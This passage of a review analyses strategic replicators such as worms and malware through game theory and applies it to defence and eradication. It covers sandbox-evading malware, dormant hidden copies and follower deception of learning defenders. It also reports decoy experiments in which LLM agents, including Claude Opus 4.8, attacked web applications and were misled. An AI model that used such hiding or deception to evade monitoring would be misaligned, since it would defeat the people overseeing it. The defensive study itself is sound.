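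For the malware, the theorem covers only the special case in which it gains from killing solely through the final death toll and patches can't cure infected devices. The best plan is then to infect devices first and kill them later. In other cases, the best plan can be more complicated. In one numerical example, the malware kills from the outset, pauses at about the time the network lifts its restrictions so that it can infect the devices that have become reachable, and then resumes killing.

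Khouzani and colleagues report that the equilibrium defence gives a "220% to 270% reduction" in damage compared with the best defence that never changes. Damage can't fall by more than 100%, so they may have divided by the smaller figure. If so, the true reduction would be between 55% and 73%, depending on exactly what they divided. The equilibrium defence also tolerates poor timing, since damage rose by less than 9% when devices mistimed their switches by up to half the whole period.

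Lu, Xu and Yi (2016), in *Optimizing Active Cyber Defense*, analysed a contest without a deadline. Their defender fights malware with "white" worms, programs that spread in the same way but clean up the machines they reach. If x is the share of machines the defender holds, then

dx/dt = (D − A)·x·(1 − x)

where D and A are the defender's and the attacker's power. Each side can choose anything between a low and a high level of power, and more power costs more. The attacker's costs include the risk of exposing its best tools, such as attacks on flaws the defender doesn't yet know about.

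Extra power moves x at a rate proportional to x·(1 − x), which is largest when each side holds half the network. A side should therefore escalate only when its share is in a middle range. If it holds very little, escalating gains it too little to outweigh the penalty, and if it holds nearly everything, there is too little left to win. If the penalty is large enough, the side should never escalate.

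In one of Lu and colleagues' examples, the defender escalates while it holds between about 15% and 85% of the network. Escalation costs the attacker more, so the attacker escalates only while the defender holds between 21% and 79%. When both escalate, their efforts cancel out and neither side's share grows. If the defender starts with 80%, it escalates alone until it reaches 85%. It could take the rest, since the attacker isn't escalating, but the cost would outweigh the benefit. Players in the vaccination game also stop short of eradication because they weigh their own costs.

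This conclusion depends on the assumption that an infected machine is equally harmful whether it is one of thousands or the last one left. A defender who expects the attacker's tools to improve would have reason to remove every infection. Low activity is also ambiguous in this model, because the attacker may have weak tools or may be reluctant to reveal strong ones.

### Whether many copies can hold back

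A single planner sets the pace for every copy in these models. When copies can differ, a slow pace may not last.

In the first illustration, each copy bears the full penalty for its own speed, so a copy that exceeds the best speed harms only itself. Often the penalty is partly shared, because one conspicuous copy may lead the defender to discover the worm, after which every machine receives a patch. In the second illustration, half of the penalty falls on the copy that causes it and the other half on all copies equally, with g0 = 0.1 and c = 0.5 as before. If every copy spreads at speed 1, they all grow at 0.4 per day. A rare copy that spreads at speed 2 grows at 0.65, because the others bear half of its penalty. Fast copies therefore become more common while new hosts are plentiful. Once all copies spread at speed 2, each grows at −0.1 and the population shrinks.

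Selection has then removed the restraint and also achieved what the defender was trying to do. But selection needs variation, and copies of a program, unlike those of a biological virus, are normally exact. A worm written to spread slowly may therefore keep doing so through millions of copies. A fast version can still arise from a programming error or because someone else edits the worm. Copies that each decide how to behave would also vary, although copies running the same program on the same information should reach the same decision.

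*Strategies of Computer Worms* (2005), a textbook chapter, provides a little evidence about restraint in real worms. Some worm writers set their worms to run for a limited time, which is an extreme form of restraint. This worked for the first version of Welchia, a worm that tried to remove another worm called Blaster and shut itself down in early 2004. In many other worms, the stopping routine had bugs and the worm ran indefinitely. According to the chapter, other people also often modified worms to give them "endless" life. These cases confirm that both bugs and outside modification do undo restraint, but the chapter doesn't count them, so it can't establish how often restraint fails.

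A shared plan is the way to coordinate copies that takes the least communication. Khouzani and Sarkar's attacker calculates the switching times before the release and builds them into the code, so the infected devices need no further contact with each other. But such a plan can't account for anything the defender does later.

Copies that communicate can adjust how fast they spread, but the defender may notice the traffic from their messages, and clocks on different machines may be out of sync. Eshghi and colleagues leave coordination among infected machines out of their model for these reasons, and note that neither Regin nor Stuxnet relied on it. Their passive variant avoids the problem of copies spreading too fast by using copies that cannot spread.

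### Stopping without a centre

Most worms keep trying to infect machines long after they have reached nearly all the vulnerable ones, and defenders typically use this activity to find the infected machines. In *Self-Stopping Worms*, Ma, Voelker and Savage (2005) showed that a worm could instead stop once it had taken over the vulnerable population, without a central command, messages between copies or any additional traffic.

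This is possible because a copy's own contacts carry information about the whole outbreak. Early on, nearly every vulnerable machine it reaches is uninfected. Later, most of them already have the worm. A standard model of how rumours spread works as an illustration: people pass on a story until they keep meeting others who have heard it. Let each copy contact vulnerable machines at random and, whenever it meets one that is already infected, stop for good with probability 1/k. The share s of machines that escape infection then satisfies

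s = e^(−(k + 1)·(1 − s))

If copies stop spreading at the first such meeting (k = 1), about 20% of the machines never receive a copy. The share is 6% with k = 2 and 2% with k = 3. All the copies eventually stop spreading, although none of them has a count of the others.

Selection also acts less strongly against this kind of restraint than against a slow pace from the start. In the illustration with the shared penalty, a copy at speed 2 outgrows one at speed 1 only while more than three quarters of the machines are uninfected. Below that, it finds too few new hosts to make up for the extra removal it brings on itself. A copy that holds back early gives up growth that a faster copy could take, but a self-stopping worm goes quiet when there is little left to gain. Many independent copies can therefore sustain fast spread followed by silence more easily than slow, steady spread.

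A worm that has stopped spreading can't replace the copies it loses as owners replace and reinstall machines. At a removal rate g0 of 0.1 per day, half of its copies are gone within a week. To persist, it has to start spreading again at some point, but a silent copy makes no contacts that could indicate when. It needs a timer set in advance or a signal from outside, and the defender may be able to detect or block a signal.

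## Models of defence against a planning opponent

A strategic replicator can choose how fast to spread, and it can also look at the defences before choosing where to attack. Much of the theory on this comes from research on terrorism, because governments have to protect the same places against both attackers and accidents. Berman and Gavious (2006) drew the same distinction between ordinary epidemics and those that terrorists start.

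### Dividing a budget

*Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) compares two versions of a problem in which a defender divides a limited budget among several sites, and either chance or an adversary decides which site is hit. The defender should concentrate the budget on the sites where it has the most impact if chance decides, but spread it to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable sites if an adversary does. Neither solution matches the common practice of dividing a budget proportionally.

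A later paper, *Allocating multiple defensive resources in a zero-sum game setting* (Golany, Goldberg and Rothblum, 2012), restates the model and shows where the two rules come from. A site suffers damage v if it is hit while undefended, and each unit of budget spent there reduces the damage by e, down to zero. If the site is hit at random with probability p, a unit spent there prevents p·e of damage on average. The defender should therefore protect the site with the highest p·e completely before moving on to the next, so at most one site ends up partly protected.

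An adversary will hit whichever site has the most damage left to do. The defender should bring the worst site down to the level of the second worst, then lower both together, and so on until the money runs out at some common level θ. Each site with v above θ receives

x = (v − θ)/e

and the others receive nothing.

Suppose three sites would suffer damage of 100, 60 and 30 if hit, and a random hit would land on them with probabilities of 10%, 60% and 30%. The defender has a budget of 60 units, and each unit removes one unit of damage.

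| Allocation to the three sites | Expected damage from chance | Damage from a planner |
|---|---|---|
| Best against chance (0, 60, 0) | 19 | 100 |
| Best against a planner (50, 10, 0) | 44 | 50 |
| In proportion to the damage at stake (32, 19, 9) | 38 | 68 |

Preparing for the wrong opponent roughly doubles the damage in either direction.

Defences against a planner can also be harder to build up in stages. With one kind of resource, a larger budget never requires the defender to take anything away from a site, but with two kinds it may. In one example from the 2012 paper, a defender who acquires a second kind of resource should then move the entire stock of the first from one site to the other. Leaving it in place makes the worst possible damage 70% higher.

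### Randomised defence

A defender can split money between sites, but a guard can only be in one place at a time. Suppose a replicator can enter a network by either of two equally valuable routes, A and B, and the defender has one guard. If the route is random and is A 90% of the time, the defender should always guard A, and 10% of attempts get through. A planner who sees that A is always guarded will take B and get through every time.

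If the defender instead guards A with probability p, the planner takes the less protected route and succeeds with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. That probability is lowest when p is one half, so the best defence is to choose between the routes at random with equal probability, and half of all attempts then succeed.

Choosing evenly protects against a planner but lets through half of the attempts that chance directs. A defender who is unsure which opponent it faces should therefore keep guarding A as long as the probability of a planner is below 4/9, or about 44%. Randomising also requires keeping the draw secret, because a planner that knows only the odds gets through half the time, while one that can read the day's schedule gets through every time.

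When the opponent is a replicator, these percentages apply to every attempt at transmission. A defender who relies on the old pattern expects guarding A to cut the transmission rate b by 90%, which would stop any outbreak with an R0 below 10. Against a planner, the best random guarding cuts b by half, so it stops only outbreaks with an R0 below 2.

In *Game-Theoretic Malware Detection*, MacQueen and Wright (2020) applied this reasoning to antivirus software. None of the 86 tools in their data detects more than 84% of the flaws that malware exploits, and few organisations can afford to run them all. In their model, the defender commits to probabilities for running each tool or set of tools. The attacker knows these probabilities and picks the most rewarding flaw to exploit. MacQueen and Wright estimated detection rates from past scans of malware samples and took the payoffs from severity scores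 in a public database of software flaws.

The defender's score in this game is negative, and zero would be perfect. If the defender can run only one tool at a time, the best fixed choice scores −3.528 and the best random mix scores −2.341, which reduces the loss by about a third. The mix uses the best fixed tool less than 2% of the time. It also beats the best fixed set of four tools, which scores −2.591, even though it runs only one tool at a time.

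The mix had to do at least as well as the fixed choice, because a fixed choice is a mix with all the probability on one option. Only the size of the gap is informative, and it depends on rough estimates of what attackers want. The attacker in the model also cannot change the detection rates, whereas a real one could rewrite its program to evade the tools.

### Attacks aimed at a network

Most networks have many owners, who each protect their own machines. In *Network security and contagion*, Acemoglu, Malekian and Ozdaglar (2016) let each owner choose the probability that its machine is immune, with more protection costing more. An infection enters at one machine and spreads along every connection between machines that are not immune.

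If the entry point is random and all positions in the network are alike, owners invest too little, much as parents vaccinate too little in the vaccination game. If an attacker sees the investments and picks the entry point, protection also pushes the attack towards somebody else. Owners may then compete to avoid being the easiest target and invest more than is good for them as a group.

In an example with two linked machines, the best level of protection for both owners together is 0.63, but each chooses 0.66 when an attacker picks the target. As an illustration, the same cost formula gives 0.59 when the entry point is random. Whether owners overinvest depends on how precisely the attacker can aim. Aiming is costly in the model, and if the cost is high enough, the attacker strikes almost at random and owners underinvest again. De Witte, Frasca and colleagues (2019) studied a different network,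 in which contacts share sensitive information. Random attack always leads to underinvestment there too, but this conclusion may not hold when attackers target the least protected.

In uneven networks, some owners should protect themselves less against a planning attacker than against an infection that starts at random. Extra protection can steer the attacker towards a large group of machines close to the owner, and the infection is more likely to reach the owner from there.

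All this makes local results hard to interpret. If infections at a company fall after it hardens its machines, some of the attacks may have moved to its neighbours, and part of the benefit will disappear once the neighbours harden their own machines. The model may also understate the problem, because its attacker plans only the entry point. A replicator that planned every step could avoid well-protected machines throughout.

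### When only the defender can plan

*Optimizing Cancer Treatment Using Game Theory* (Staňková, Brown and colleagues, 2018) describes treatment as a leader-follower game. The physician leads by moving first, and only the physician can plan, because cancer cells adapt through selection and cannot prepare for a drug they have not yet met.

If each side responds only to what the other is currently doing, they may settle at an equilibrium. A physician who can predict the cells' response to every possible treatment can instead choose the treatment with the best eventual outcome. That outcome is never worse for the patient than the equilibrium and is usually better.

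Staňková and colleagues argue that standard treatment of metastatic cancer wastes this advantage. Physicians typically repeat the same treatment cycle at the highest tolerable dose until the tumour grows again, so cells that adapt to one cycle are already adapted to the next. A physician who changes drugs only after the tumour has progressed becomes the follower.

In one review's simulation of a prostate cancer in which 95% of the cells are sensitive to hormone therapy, continuous treatment lets resistant cells take over. Pausing treatment once the tumour has shrunk by half gives better control, because sensitive cells grow faster than resistant ones without the drug and crowd them out. Physicians can also probe a tumour with short pulses of different drugs to estimate how many cells resist each. Or they can set a trap, using one drug to select for a kind of resistance and a second to kill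 the cells that have it. The review cites a few successful trials based on evolutionary principles, but much of its case rests on theory and simulation.

*Stackelberg evolutionary game theory* (Stein, Salvioli and colleagues, 2023) examines when this kind of foresight helps. In one of its fishery models, the fish do not change until harvesting effort reaches 0.45. Beyond that, the population splits into two types that are harder to catch. A manager who treats the fish as fixed may harvest past this point, while one who anticipates the split stops at it.

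This is good advice for a defender trying to contain a replicator, but not for one trying to eradicate it. In the same equations, an effort above 1 would wipe out fish that never changed, but no effort would wipe out fish that can evolve far enough from the type the gear catches best (illustration).

Stein and colleagues also proved that a defender sometimes gains nothing from foresight. This happens when the defender cares only about the size of the population and the followers affect one another only through their total number. Evolution then leads to the trait that maximizes the population under the defender's policy. Near that maximum, small changes in the trait barely affect population size, so a defender who anticipates them chooses the same policy as one who keeps responding to the current replicator. The theorem compares steady states, so it does not count any damage done while the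 defender catches up.

### When the opponent anticipates too

Moving first can still help a defender against a planner if the defender knows what the planner wants. In the two-route illustration, suppose a breach harms the defender equally on either route, but the attacker gains three times as much from B. If both sides choose at the same time, then at equilibrium the attacker splits its attempts evenly and half of them succeed. If the defender instead commits publicly to guarding B slightly less than three quarters of the time, B remains slightly more attractive, so the attacker always chooses it and only about a quarter of its attempts succeed.

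The attacker can undo this by hiding its preference. If it appears to value both routes equally while the defender is gathering data, the defender will guard them evenly. The attacker can then take B and succeed in half of its attempts, which doubles its expected gain.

*Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019) analyses this tactic, in which a follower consistently behaves like a different type of opponent. In *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*, Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020) proved that, for several ways the leader might learn, the follower can always compute false preferences that are optimal or nearly optimal for it. A real operator would know less about how the defender learns than these models assume. But the models show that data on a planner's past behaviour can leave a defender worse off than having no data. In the illustration, guarding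 the routes evenly holds the breach rate to 50% whatever the attacker wants or pretends to want, but a defender who believed the attacker strongly preferred A could do much worse.

The physician's other advantages also weaken against a planner, which can prepare for a countermeasure before it arrives and control what the defender learns by probing. The two-drug trap may fail because an opponent that expects the second drug can avoid the resistance to the first that would make it vulnerable to the second.

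### Using foresight against the planner

The opponent's planning also gives the defender options that do not exist against a blind replicator. GIT Sicherheit's *Advances in Terrorism Risk Analysis* points out that defenders can inform, deceive, deter or distract terrorists, but not hurricanes.

Deterrence requires an opponent that weighs its possible losses. In MacQueen and Wright's model, an attacker who cares enough about the losses from attacking expects every possible attack to leave it worse off, so it stays away. In the two-route illustration, suppose the planner gains 1 from a breach and loses 0.6 with each attempt. If the defender guards both routes equally, an attempt is worth 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1 on average, so the planner does not attack and the breach rate falls to zero. A blind replicator would keep trying, and half of its attempts would succeed. The risk of arrest or of exposing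 a valuable secret flaw might deter a worm's operators. A single copy of a program has little to lose, so deterring a replicator that plans for itself would require a threat to something it values more than individual copies.

A misinformed planner can be even easier to stop than an attacker that picks targets at random. If it believes the defender is still guarding A when the defender has moved to B, it attacks B and every attempt fails. This trick is hard to repeat, though, and bad information made little difference to the attacker in Khouzani and Sarkar's worm model.

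Defenders can also adapt as they learn. MacQueen and Wright's program recalculates the best mix of tools in seconds if the defender runs one or two at a time, and in about half an hour for four. A defender who notices that attackers have changed targets can therefore respond quickly, though this gives the attackers another chance to mislead the defender.

Several groups have tested decoys on AI attackers. A blind worm can also hit a decoy, but only an opponent that forms beliefs can be misled into thinking it has succeeded. In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026), a language model plans fake pages and credentials for web applications with real flaws. Once a visitor reveals itself as an attacker, for example by using a fake credential, a router sends all its later requests to an isolated copy of the application.

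With this defence, Claude Opus 4.8 compromised the real application in 5 of 40 tasks, down from 26. For ARTEX, an attack framework that criminals and spies have used in real intrusions, the number fell from 20 of 40 to zero, although nine of the 40 tasks had no valid run with the decoys. On 20 new tasks not used in designing the defence, it fell from 15 to zero. In about half of the runs with decoys, ARTEX's attacks worked on the copy instead of the real application. It reported a planted fake secret as genuine in 30 of 120 tasks, despite instructions to be sceptical of convenient shortcuts.

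In an earlier experiment in *Perry* (2025), decoys also absorbed an AI attacker's effort, drawing about 90% of its commands. Successful data thefts fell from two in ten trials to none, which is too small a difference to mean much by itself.

Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, compared decoys with closing the flaw. A small language model stole records in all 20 sessions when a working key was exposed. It stole none when the defender removed the key or replaced it with a fake one. The fake key therefore prevented no more thefts than removing the key, but it let the defender identify and cut off the attacker in 19 of 20 sessions. In a separate exploratory run, another small model ignored decoys placed beside a real leak and went directly to the leak.

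These results are compatible. Roh and colleagues left the flaws open, as a defender must when no patch exists, and the decoys and router prevented most of the break-ins. When the defender can close the flaw, a decoy serves mainly as an alarm, which AI systems can set off by mistake. In one of Ghifiardi's tests, a legitimate AI agent lost access after using the fake key instead of the valid one it had been given.

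The attackers in these experiments did not learn from one run to the next. Roh and colleagues' router also assesses each visitor separately, and requests that an attacker sends before being identified still reach the real application. Each copy of a replicator might arrive as a new visitor. If the copies shared what they learned, a decoy that fooled the first few might not fool the rest.

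## Models of hiding, searching and declaring eradication

A defender who can no longer find any copies of a replicator has to decide whether any are left. Any survivors will spread again if the defender stops searching too early, but searching after the last copy is gone wastes money. In the models so far, eradication happens when the number of copies reaches zero. The defender can't observe that number directly and has to infer it from searches that found nothing, which can mislead if the replicator hides.

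### Inferring absence from clean sweeps

Conservation agencies often declare an animal pest eradicated after two years without a detection, and a weed after three to five. *Invasive species eradication* criticises these periods as arbitrary and recommends calculating the probability of absence instead. Let A be the probability, before the final searches, that the species is gone, and S the probability that those searches would find it if it were still there. If they find nothing, the probability of absence is

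A/(1 − S·(1 − A))

If searches find nothing, an agency that was 50% sure of eradication beforehand needs an S of 0.9 to become about 91% sure, while one that was 80% sure needs only 0.6. The starting probability depends on how thorough the removal was. The review describes two identical islands where managers put out poison for rats but left large gaps in the bait on one. If the same search finds no rats on either island, it justifies less confidence on the one with the gaps.

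Suppose a defender thinks a worm is equally likely to have survived somewhere in a network or to be gone. A sweep, meaning a search of the whole network, detects a surviving worm 95% of the time. The chance that a survivor escapes two sweeps is 0.05², or 0.0025, so after two clean sweeps the probability that the worm survives is 0.0025/1.0025, about 0.25%. Now suppose the worm recognises sweeps and becomes inactive, which lowers the detection probability to 10%. It then escapes both sweeps with probability 0.81, and the probability that it survives is 0.81/1.81, about 45%, even though the defender has seen the same two clean sweeps. At 10% detection, the defender would need 57 clean sweeps to get the probability down to 0.25%.

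The defender usually won't know which kind of worm it faces. If it assumes only a one in ten chance that the worm can recognise sweeps, the probability that the worm has survived after two clean sweeps is 7.7%, about thirty times as high as if the defender ignored that possibility. Three more clean sweeps reduce this only to 5.6%, because they practically rule out the survival of a worm that can't recognise sweeps, which the defender was already fairly sure was gone.

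These figures also depend on each sweep being an independent chance to find the worm. If the 5% failure rate comes from a blind spot that every sweep shares, the worm's probability of survival stays at about 5% however often the defender repeats the search.

A careful programme can also miss a blind replicator, as happened with polio in Nigeria. In August 2016, two years after the country's last reported case, health officials reported two new cases in the north-eastern state of Borno, and two more in September. *Continued Endemic Wild Poliovirus Transmission in Security-Compromised Areas* (Nnadi, Damisa and colleagues, 2017) reports that genetic differences pointed to prolonged undetected transmission. An insurgency had kept vaccination and surveillance teams out of parts of the state. According to *Historical reconstruction of inaccessibility status in Local Government Areas*, many people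 in the programme had believed that the populations there were too small and dispersed to sustain the virus.

The surveillance relied mainly on finding paralysed patients. *Another look at silent circulation of poliovirus in small populations* says that about 1 in 200 infections with the type of virus found in Borno causes paralysis. At that rate, there is a 37% chance that 200 infections cause no paralysis.

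Waiting helps against most blind replicators, because survivors multiply and become easier to find. If each copy has a 10% chance of detection in a sweep and a lone survivor multiplies fivefold between sweeps, there are 1, 5 and 25 copies to find in three successive sweeps, and the chance of missing every one is about 4%. If the survivor stays dormant, neither spreading nor acting, the chance of missing it all three times is 73%. If survival and eradication were equally likely before the sweeps, three clean sweeps leave a 4% probability of survival in the first case and 42% in the second. *Invasive species eradication* includes this kind of growth in its calculations for large areas. The assumption is reasonable for rats but fails for a replicator that can postpone its growth.

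### Where to hide and where to look

Mathematicians have studied hiding as a search game since the 1960s. In the basic version, a hider puts a target in one of n boxes and a searcher looks in one box at a time. Each look in the right box finds the target with probability q. The searcher tries to minimize the expected time to find the target, and the hider tries to maximize it. *A Review of Minimum Cost Box Searching Games* (Lidbetter, 2025) traces this version to a 1963 paper by Bram.

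If the boxes are all alike and each look takes one unit of time, the hider should pick a box at random. The searcher should start at a random box and go round them all in a fixed cycle until it finds the target. The expected search time is then

n/q − (n − 1)/2

With ten boxes, this is 6 looks if q is 0.95 and 95.5 if q is 0.1. The hider's choice of box matters much less than q. If the searcher always starts from the same box and the hider takes the last one in the cycle, the expected time rises by only 4.5 looks, to n/q.

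Moving between boxes does not help the hider much more. Even if it can change boxes after every look and sees which boxes the searcher has already opened, a searcher who picks each box independently at random still finds it in n/q looks on average. The hider escapes indefinitely only if it knows where the searcher will look next.

When some boxes take longer to search, or searches of them fail more often, the hider should favour them. A natural plan is to choose each box with probability proportional to its search time divided by its detection probability, which leaves the searcher with no best place to start. Lidbetter shows that this plan is optimal if the detection probability is the same for every box, but not always if it differs.

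The searcher in this game knows that there is something to find and needs to find it only once, whereas eradication requires finding everything. In *Caching and Accumulation Games*, Zólomy, Jánosik and colleagues (2023) analyse a game in which the hider distributes d objects among n boxes and the searcher opens k boxes per turn. If any opened box contains an object, the hider hands one over. The searcher wins by collecting all d objects and loses on the first turn it finds nothing. With enough boxes, its chance of winning is k^d divided by the number of ways to distribute the objects. With ten boxes and three opened per turn, that is 30% for one object, 16% for two and 12% for three. Zólomy and colleagues also proved that if the searcher can open at least two boxes per turn, its chance of winning does not approach zero as the number of objects grows.

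In an accumulation game, a hider stores material at several sites and wins if enough of it escapes the searcher. Ruckle and Kikuta's *Special Classes of Quiet Accumulation Games* (2003) gives the examples of a terrorist group gathering material and a polluter concealing waste. In the simplest version, the hider divides h units of material among n sites, the searcher confiscates whatever is at r of them, and the hider wins if at least 1 unit is left.

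Suppose there are ten sites, and a hider with 2 units wins if at least 1 unit escapes the search. If the searcher can check only five sites, the hider can put 0.2 at each of the ten and always win, because the five unchecked sites hold exactly 1 unit. If the searcher can check six, this plan always fails. The hider should then put a full unit at each of two random sites, which gives a two-in-three chance that at least one escapes. One extra inspection changes the best plan from scattering the material to concentrating it, so a searcher who has just increased its inspections may be looking for the wrong pattern.

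Ruckle conjectured that the hider can always do best by putting equal amounts at some number of randomly chosen sites. *On Ruckle's Conjecture on Accumulation Games* (Alpern, Fokkink and Kikuta, 2010) proved this for several cases, including the one above. The general case was still open in March 2026, according to *On Ruckle's conjecture for one-stage accumulation games* (Liu, 2026).

Ruckle and Kikuta studied a version with several turns, in which the hider adds one object per turn and the searcher checks one site per turn. If there are ten sites and the hider has to keep all of its objects for three turns, it wins 47.6% of the time when it can't see where the searcher looks, and 50.4% when it can. Watching the searches helps the hider only slightly here because the searcher chooses sites at random.

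How well these games fit a replicator depends on how much it must keep to survive. A program that can regrow from a single copy wins if the searcher skips even one site that holds a copy. If the program needs a minimum amount of computing power to keep running, the searcher can win without finding every copy.

### Malware that decides whether to act

In these games, the detection probability depends only on the box, but a real program can also affect it by varying when it acts maliciously. Antivirus software often runs a suspicious program in a sandbox, a simulated machine where the program can do no harm, and monitors its behavior. Some malware first checks for signs of a test and behaves harmlessly if it finds them.

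Sikdar, Ruan and colleagues (2022), in *Anti-Malware Sandbox Games*, model this as a leader-follower game. The antivirus developer commits to a policy for generating sandboxes. The malware's author observes the policy and chooses how likely the malware is to attack in each kind of environment. The malware can't tell a sandbox from a real machine of the same kind. If it attacks in the sandbox, the antivirus catches it. If it hides there, it goes on to the real machine, where it again either attacks or hides. The author's payoff is the share of real machines that the malware successfully attacks. The developer's payoff is the share of real machines that it defends and the malware doesn't attack.

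If the malware attacks with probability a, it succeeds on a defended machine with probability (1 − a)·a, since it has to hide first and then attack. This probability peaks at 25% when a is one half. So when every machine has the antivirus, the malware attacks half the time and the antivirus protects 75% of machines. No sandbox policy can protect more, because malware that attacks half the time always succeeds on at least 25% of machines.

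The outcome changes when some machines have no antivirus, because malware that hides on an unprotected machine gives up a guaranteed success. If all machines are of one kind and a share D of them is defended, the malware's payoff is a − D·a². The table shows the malware's best choice for three values of D.

| Machines with antivirus | How often the malware attacks | Defended machines protected | All machines successfully attacked |
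|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| 75% | 67% | 78% | 33% |
| 100% | 50% | 75% | 25% |

Sikdar and colleagues proved that whenever the antivirus covers at most half of all machines, it can protect every machine it covers. They suggest that a defender could cheaply meet this condition by adding undefended dummy machines. The dummies would have to be convincing, since they work only if the malware mistakes them for real targets that it would lose by hiding.

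At full coverage, the malware hides in half of all runs, so a clean sandbox run is only weak evidence that a program is safe. If the program was equally likely to be malicious or harmless beforehand, one clean run lowers the probability that it is malicious from one in two to one in three. The assumption that malware can't recognise a sandbox also favours the defender. Sikdar and colleagues acknowledge that real sandboxes often imitate machines imperfectly, and malware that could always tell the difference would hide in every sandbox and attack every real machine.

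### Copies kept in reserve

A replicator with many copies can hide some while the others spread. Suppose the defender removes 90% of all copies in each round, and the survivors multiply fivefold before the next. The population then halves each round (0.1 × 5 = 0.5), so 1,000 copies are gone after about ten rounds.

Now suppose that 20% of the copies are out of reach during each round. These survive along with a tenth of the other 80%, for a total of 28%. After fivefold growth, the population is 40% larger than it was at the start of the round. More thorough cleaning can't make it shrink, because even if the defender removed every copy within reach, the hidden 20% would grow back to the original number. At the original 90% removal rate, the decline stops if just one copy in nine is out of reach.

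This assumes that the hidden copies start spreading again between rounds. If they stay dormant throughout, the population doesn't grow, but the defender may be worse informed. If 200 of 1,000 copies are dormant, the 800 active ones halve each round, as the defender's model predicts, and disappear after about ten rounds. The defender then declares eradication while the 200 dormant copies remain.

Those 200 copies have not multiplied in the meantime and, like a self-stopping worm, they dwindle as owners reinstall machines. If owners reinstall a tenth of the machines each round, the last dormant copy disappears after about fifty rounds. Dormant copies can therefore outlast a campaign, but they can't last forever unless owners never reinstall some machines.

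### Searches that the replicator cannot predict

To hide during each round and spread in between, copies need to know when the rounds are coming. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) studies the value of such knowledge in a game where an attacker and a defender compete for a resource, such as a password or a computer. Either can take control at any moment by making a move, which for the defender might mean resetting the password or reinstalling the computer. Neither player finds out who is in control until it makes a move itself. Each tries to maximize the time it holds the resource, minus a penalty for each move.

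If both players move at regular intervals and neither knows the other's timing, the player whose moves cost more has a net gain of zero at equilibrium. But regular moves work badly for a defender if the attacker learns, each time it moves, when the defender last moved. The attacker can then work out the schedule, break in immediately after each of the defender's moves and stay in control nearly all the time.

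Van Dijk and colleagues proved that the defender can make this knowledge useless by drawing its waiting times from an exponential distribution. A reset is then equally likely at every moment, however long ago the last one was. The attacker's best response is to break in at regular intervals and ignore what it has learned about past resets.

Resetting at random times can greatly reduce the attacker's gain. Suppose the defender resets every 20 days and a break-in costs the attacker as much as ten days of control are worth. An attacker who knows the schedule is in control almost always, and its gain after costs is 50% of the value of free, permanent control. If the resets come at random with the same average interval, the attacker does best to break in about every 34 days. It then holds the resource 48% of the time, and its gain falls to 19%. If the defender resets more often than every ten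 days on average, breaking in is no longer worthwhile. Van Dijk and colleagues recommend such frequent resets where resetting takes little effort, for example on virtual machines, which the defender can rebuild from a clean copy.

Cleaning at random times also makes a replicator's dormant reserve less effective. If every copy in the earlier illustration knew the cleaning schedule, all of them could hide during each round, and the population would grow fivefold per round. If the copies have to guess, they lose an hour of growth for each hour they hide. A population whose copies are dormant a fifth of the time, at random, grows by only about 1% per round. If they are dormant half the time, it grows by 23%, because each round removes 90% of the active copies and the extra survivors more than make up for the lost growth. Unpredictable cleaning therefore reduces the advantage of hiding but doesn't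 eliminate it, so the defender also needs a method that works on dormant copies, such as reinstalling the machines.

In FlipIt, a reset always works. Van Dijk and colleagues also describe a variation in which a patch does not remove an attacker who got in through an unknown flaw, but reinstalling the software does. Later researchers extended the game to several resources, and *FlipDyn in Graphs* (2024) describes one extension in which a player may need to compromise all of them or only one. The second case is closer to a replicator that can regrow from any machine, and it is much harder for the defender.

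An attacker can also reveal itself by using what it controls. Van Dijk and colleagues note that a thief can read messages with a stolen decryption key without anyone noticing, but using a stolen signing key is riskier because the owner may see a message that it never signed. By the same reasoning, a replicator that only listens can stay hidden for longer than one that sends messages, spends money or runs large computations. A defender can look for this activity even if it can't recognise the program behind it.

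### What a claim of eradication has to defend

Anyone who claims to have eradicated a strategic replicator has to show that the detection probability holds for copies that are trying to avoid detection. Neither trials on ordinary copies nor records of copies caught early in the campaign can establish this. The copies caught early were probably the easiest to find, just as the last animals on an island may be the ones that avoid traps. *Invasive species eradication* recommends adding methods that don't depend on the animal touching a device, such as cameras and tests for DNA in the environment. A different method can also reveal copies that repeated sweeps with the same method all miss.

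The searches have to cover everywhere a copy could be, and confidence that the whole area is clear is lower than confidence in each part. The review's example is an area divided into ten zones, each of which managers declare clear when they are 95% sure. The probability that all ten are clear is about 60%. To be 95% sure of the whole area, managers would have to be about 99.5% sure of each zone. In a network with thousands of separately managed machines, they would have to be far surer of each one, unless a single search covers many of them at once.

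The starting probability also needs evidence. A steady fall in the number of visible copies is usually taken as a sign that removal worked, but the number would fall the same way if other copies were lying dormant. A count of the machines that the defender rebuilt from clean copies of their software, whether or not it had found anything on them, would be better evidence.

A long period without detections is evidence of eradication only if any survivors would probably have been detected by now. For rats, breeding makes this likely. If a replicator can wait, the defender has to make waiting risky, for example by rebuilding machines at random times, so that copies which never spread eventually die out. The defender can then estimate how long a given number of hidden copies could last and keep searching for at least that long.

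## Field studies of animals that learn to avoid control

Rats, possums and pigs are replicators that learn, and a single bad experience can make them much harder to kill. Researchers have put radio or GPS collars on hundreds of them before poisoning, trapping or shooting campaigns, and so have recorded what the survivors did as well as how many animals died.

### One rat on a rat-free island

In November 2004, James Russell and colleagues released one Norway rat on Motuhoropapa, a 9.5-hectare New Zealand island with no other rats. They wanted to know whether the standard methods for clearing a dense population would catch a lone invader, and they published the result in *Nature* the following year. According to the experiment's *Supplementary Methods*, the rat was an adult male that they had caught on another island in a live trap baited with chocolate. They took a DNA sample and fitted a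 radio collar.

After 26 days the rat had settled into a home range, and the team placed 15 stations in it, 25 metres apart. Each had a snap-trap baited with peanut butter, a wax tag for the rat to gnaw, and a tunnel with an ink card to record footprints. The team ran the stations for eight nights. Radio tracking showed that the rat stayed near them every night, so it probably came across them. For the last three nights, the team also set five uncovered traps baited with salmon and salami around the rat's den, handling the traps through plastic to keep human scent off. Trained dogs searched the island in January, but the team still did not catch the rat.

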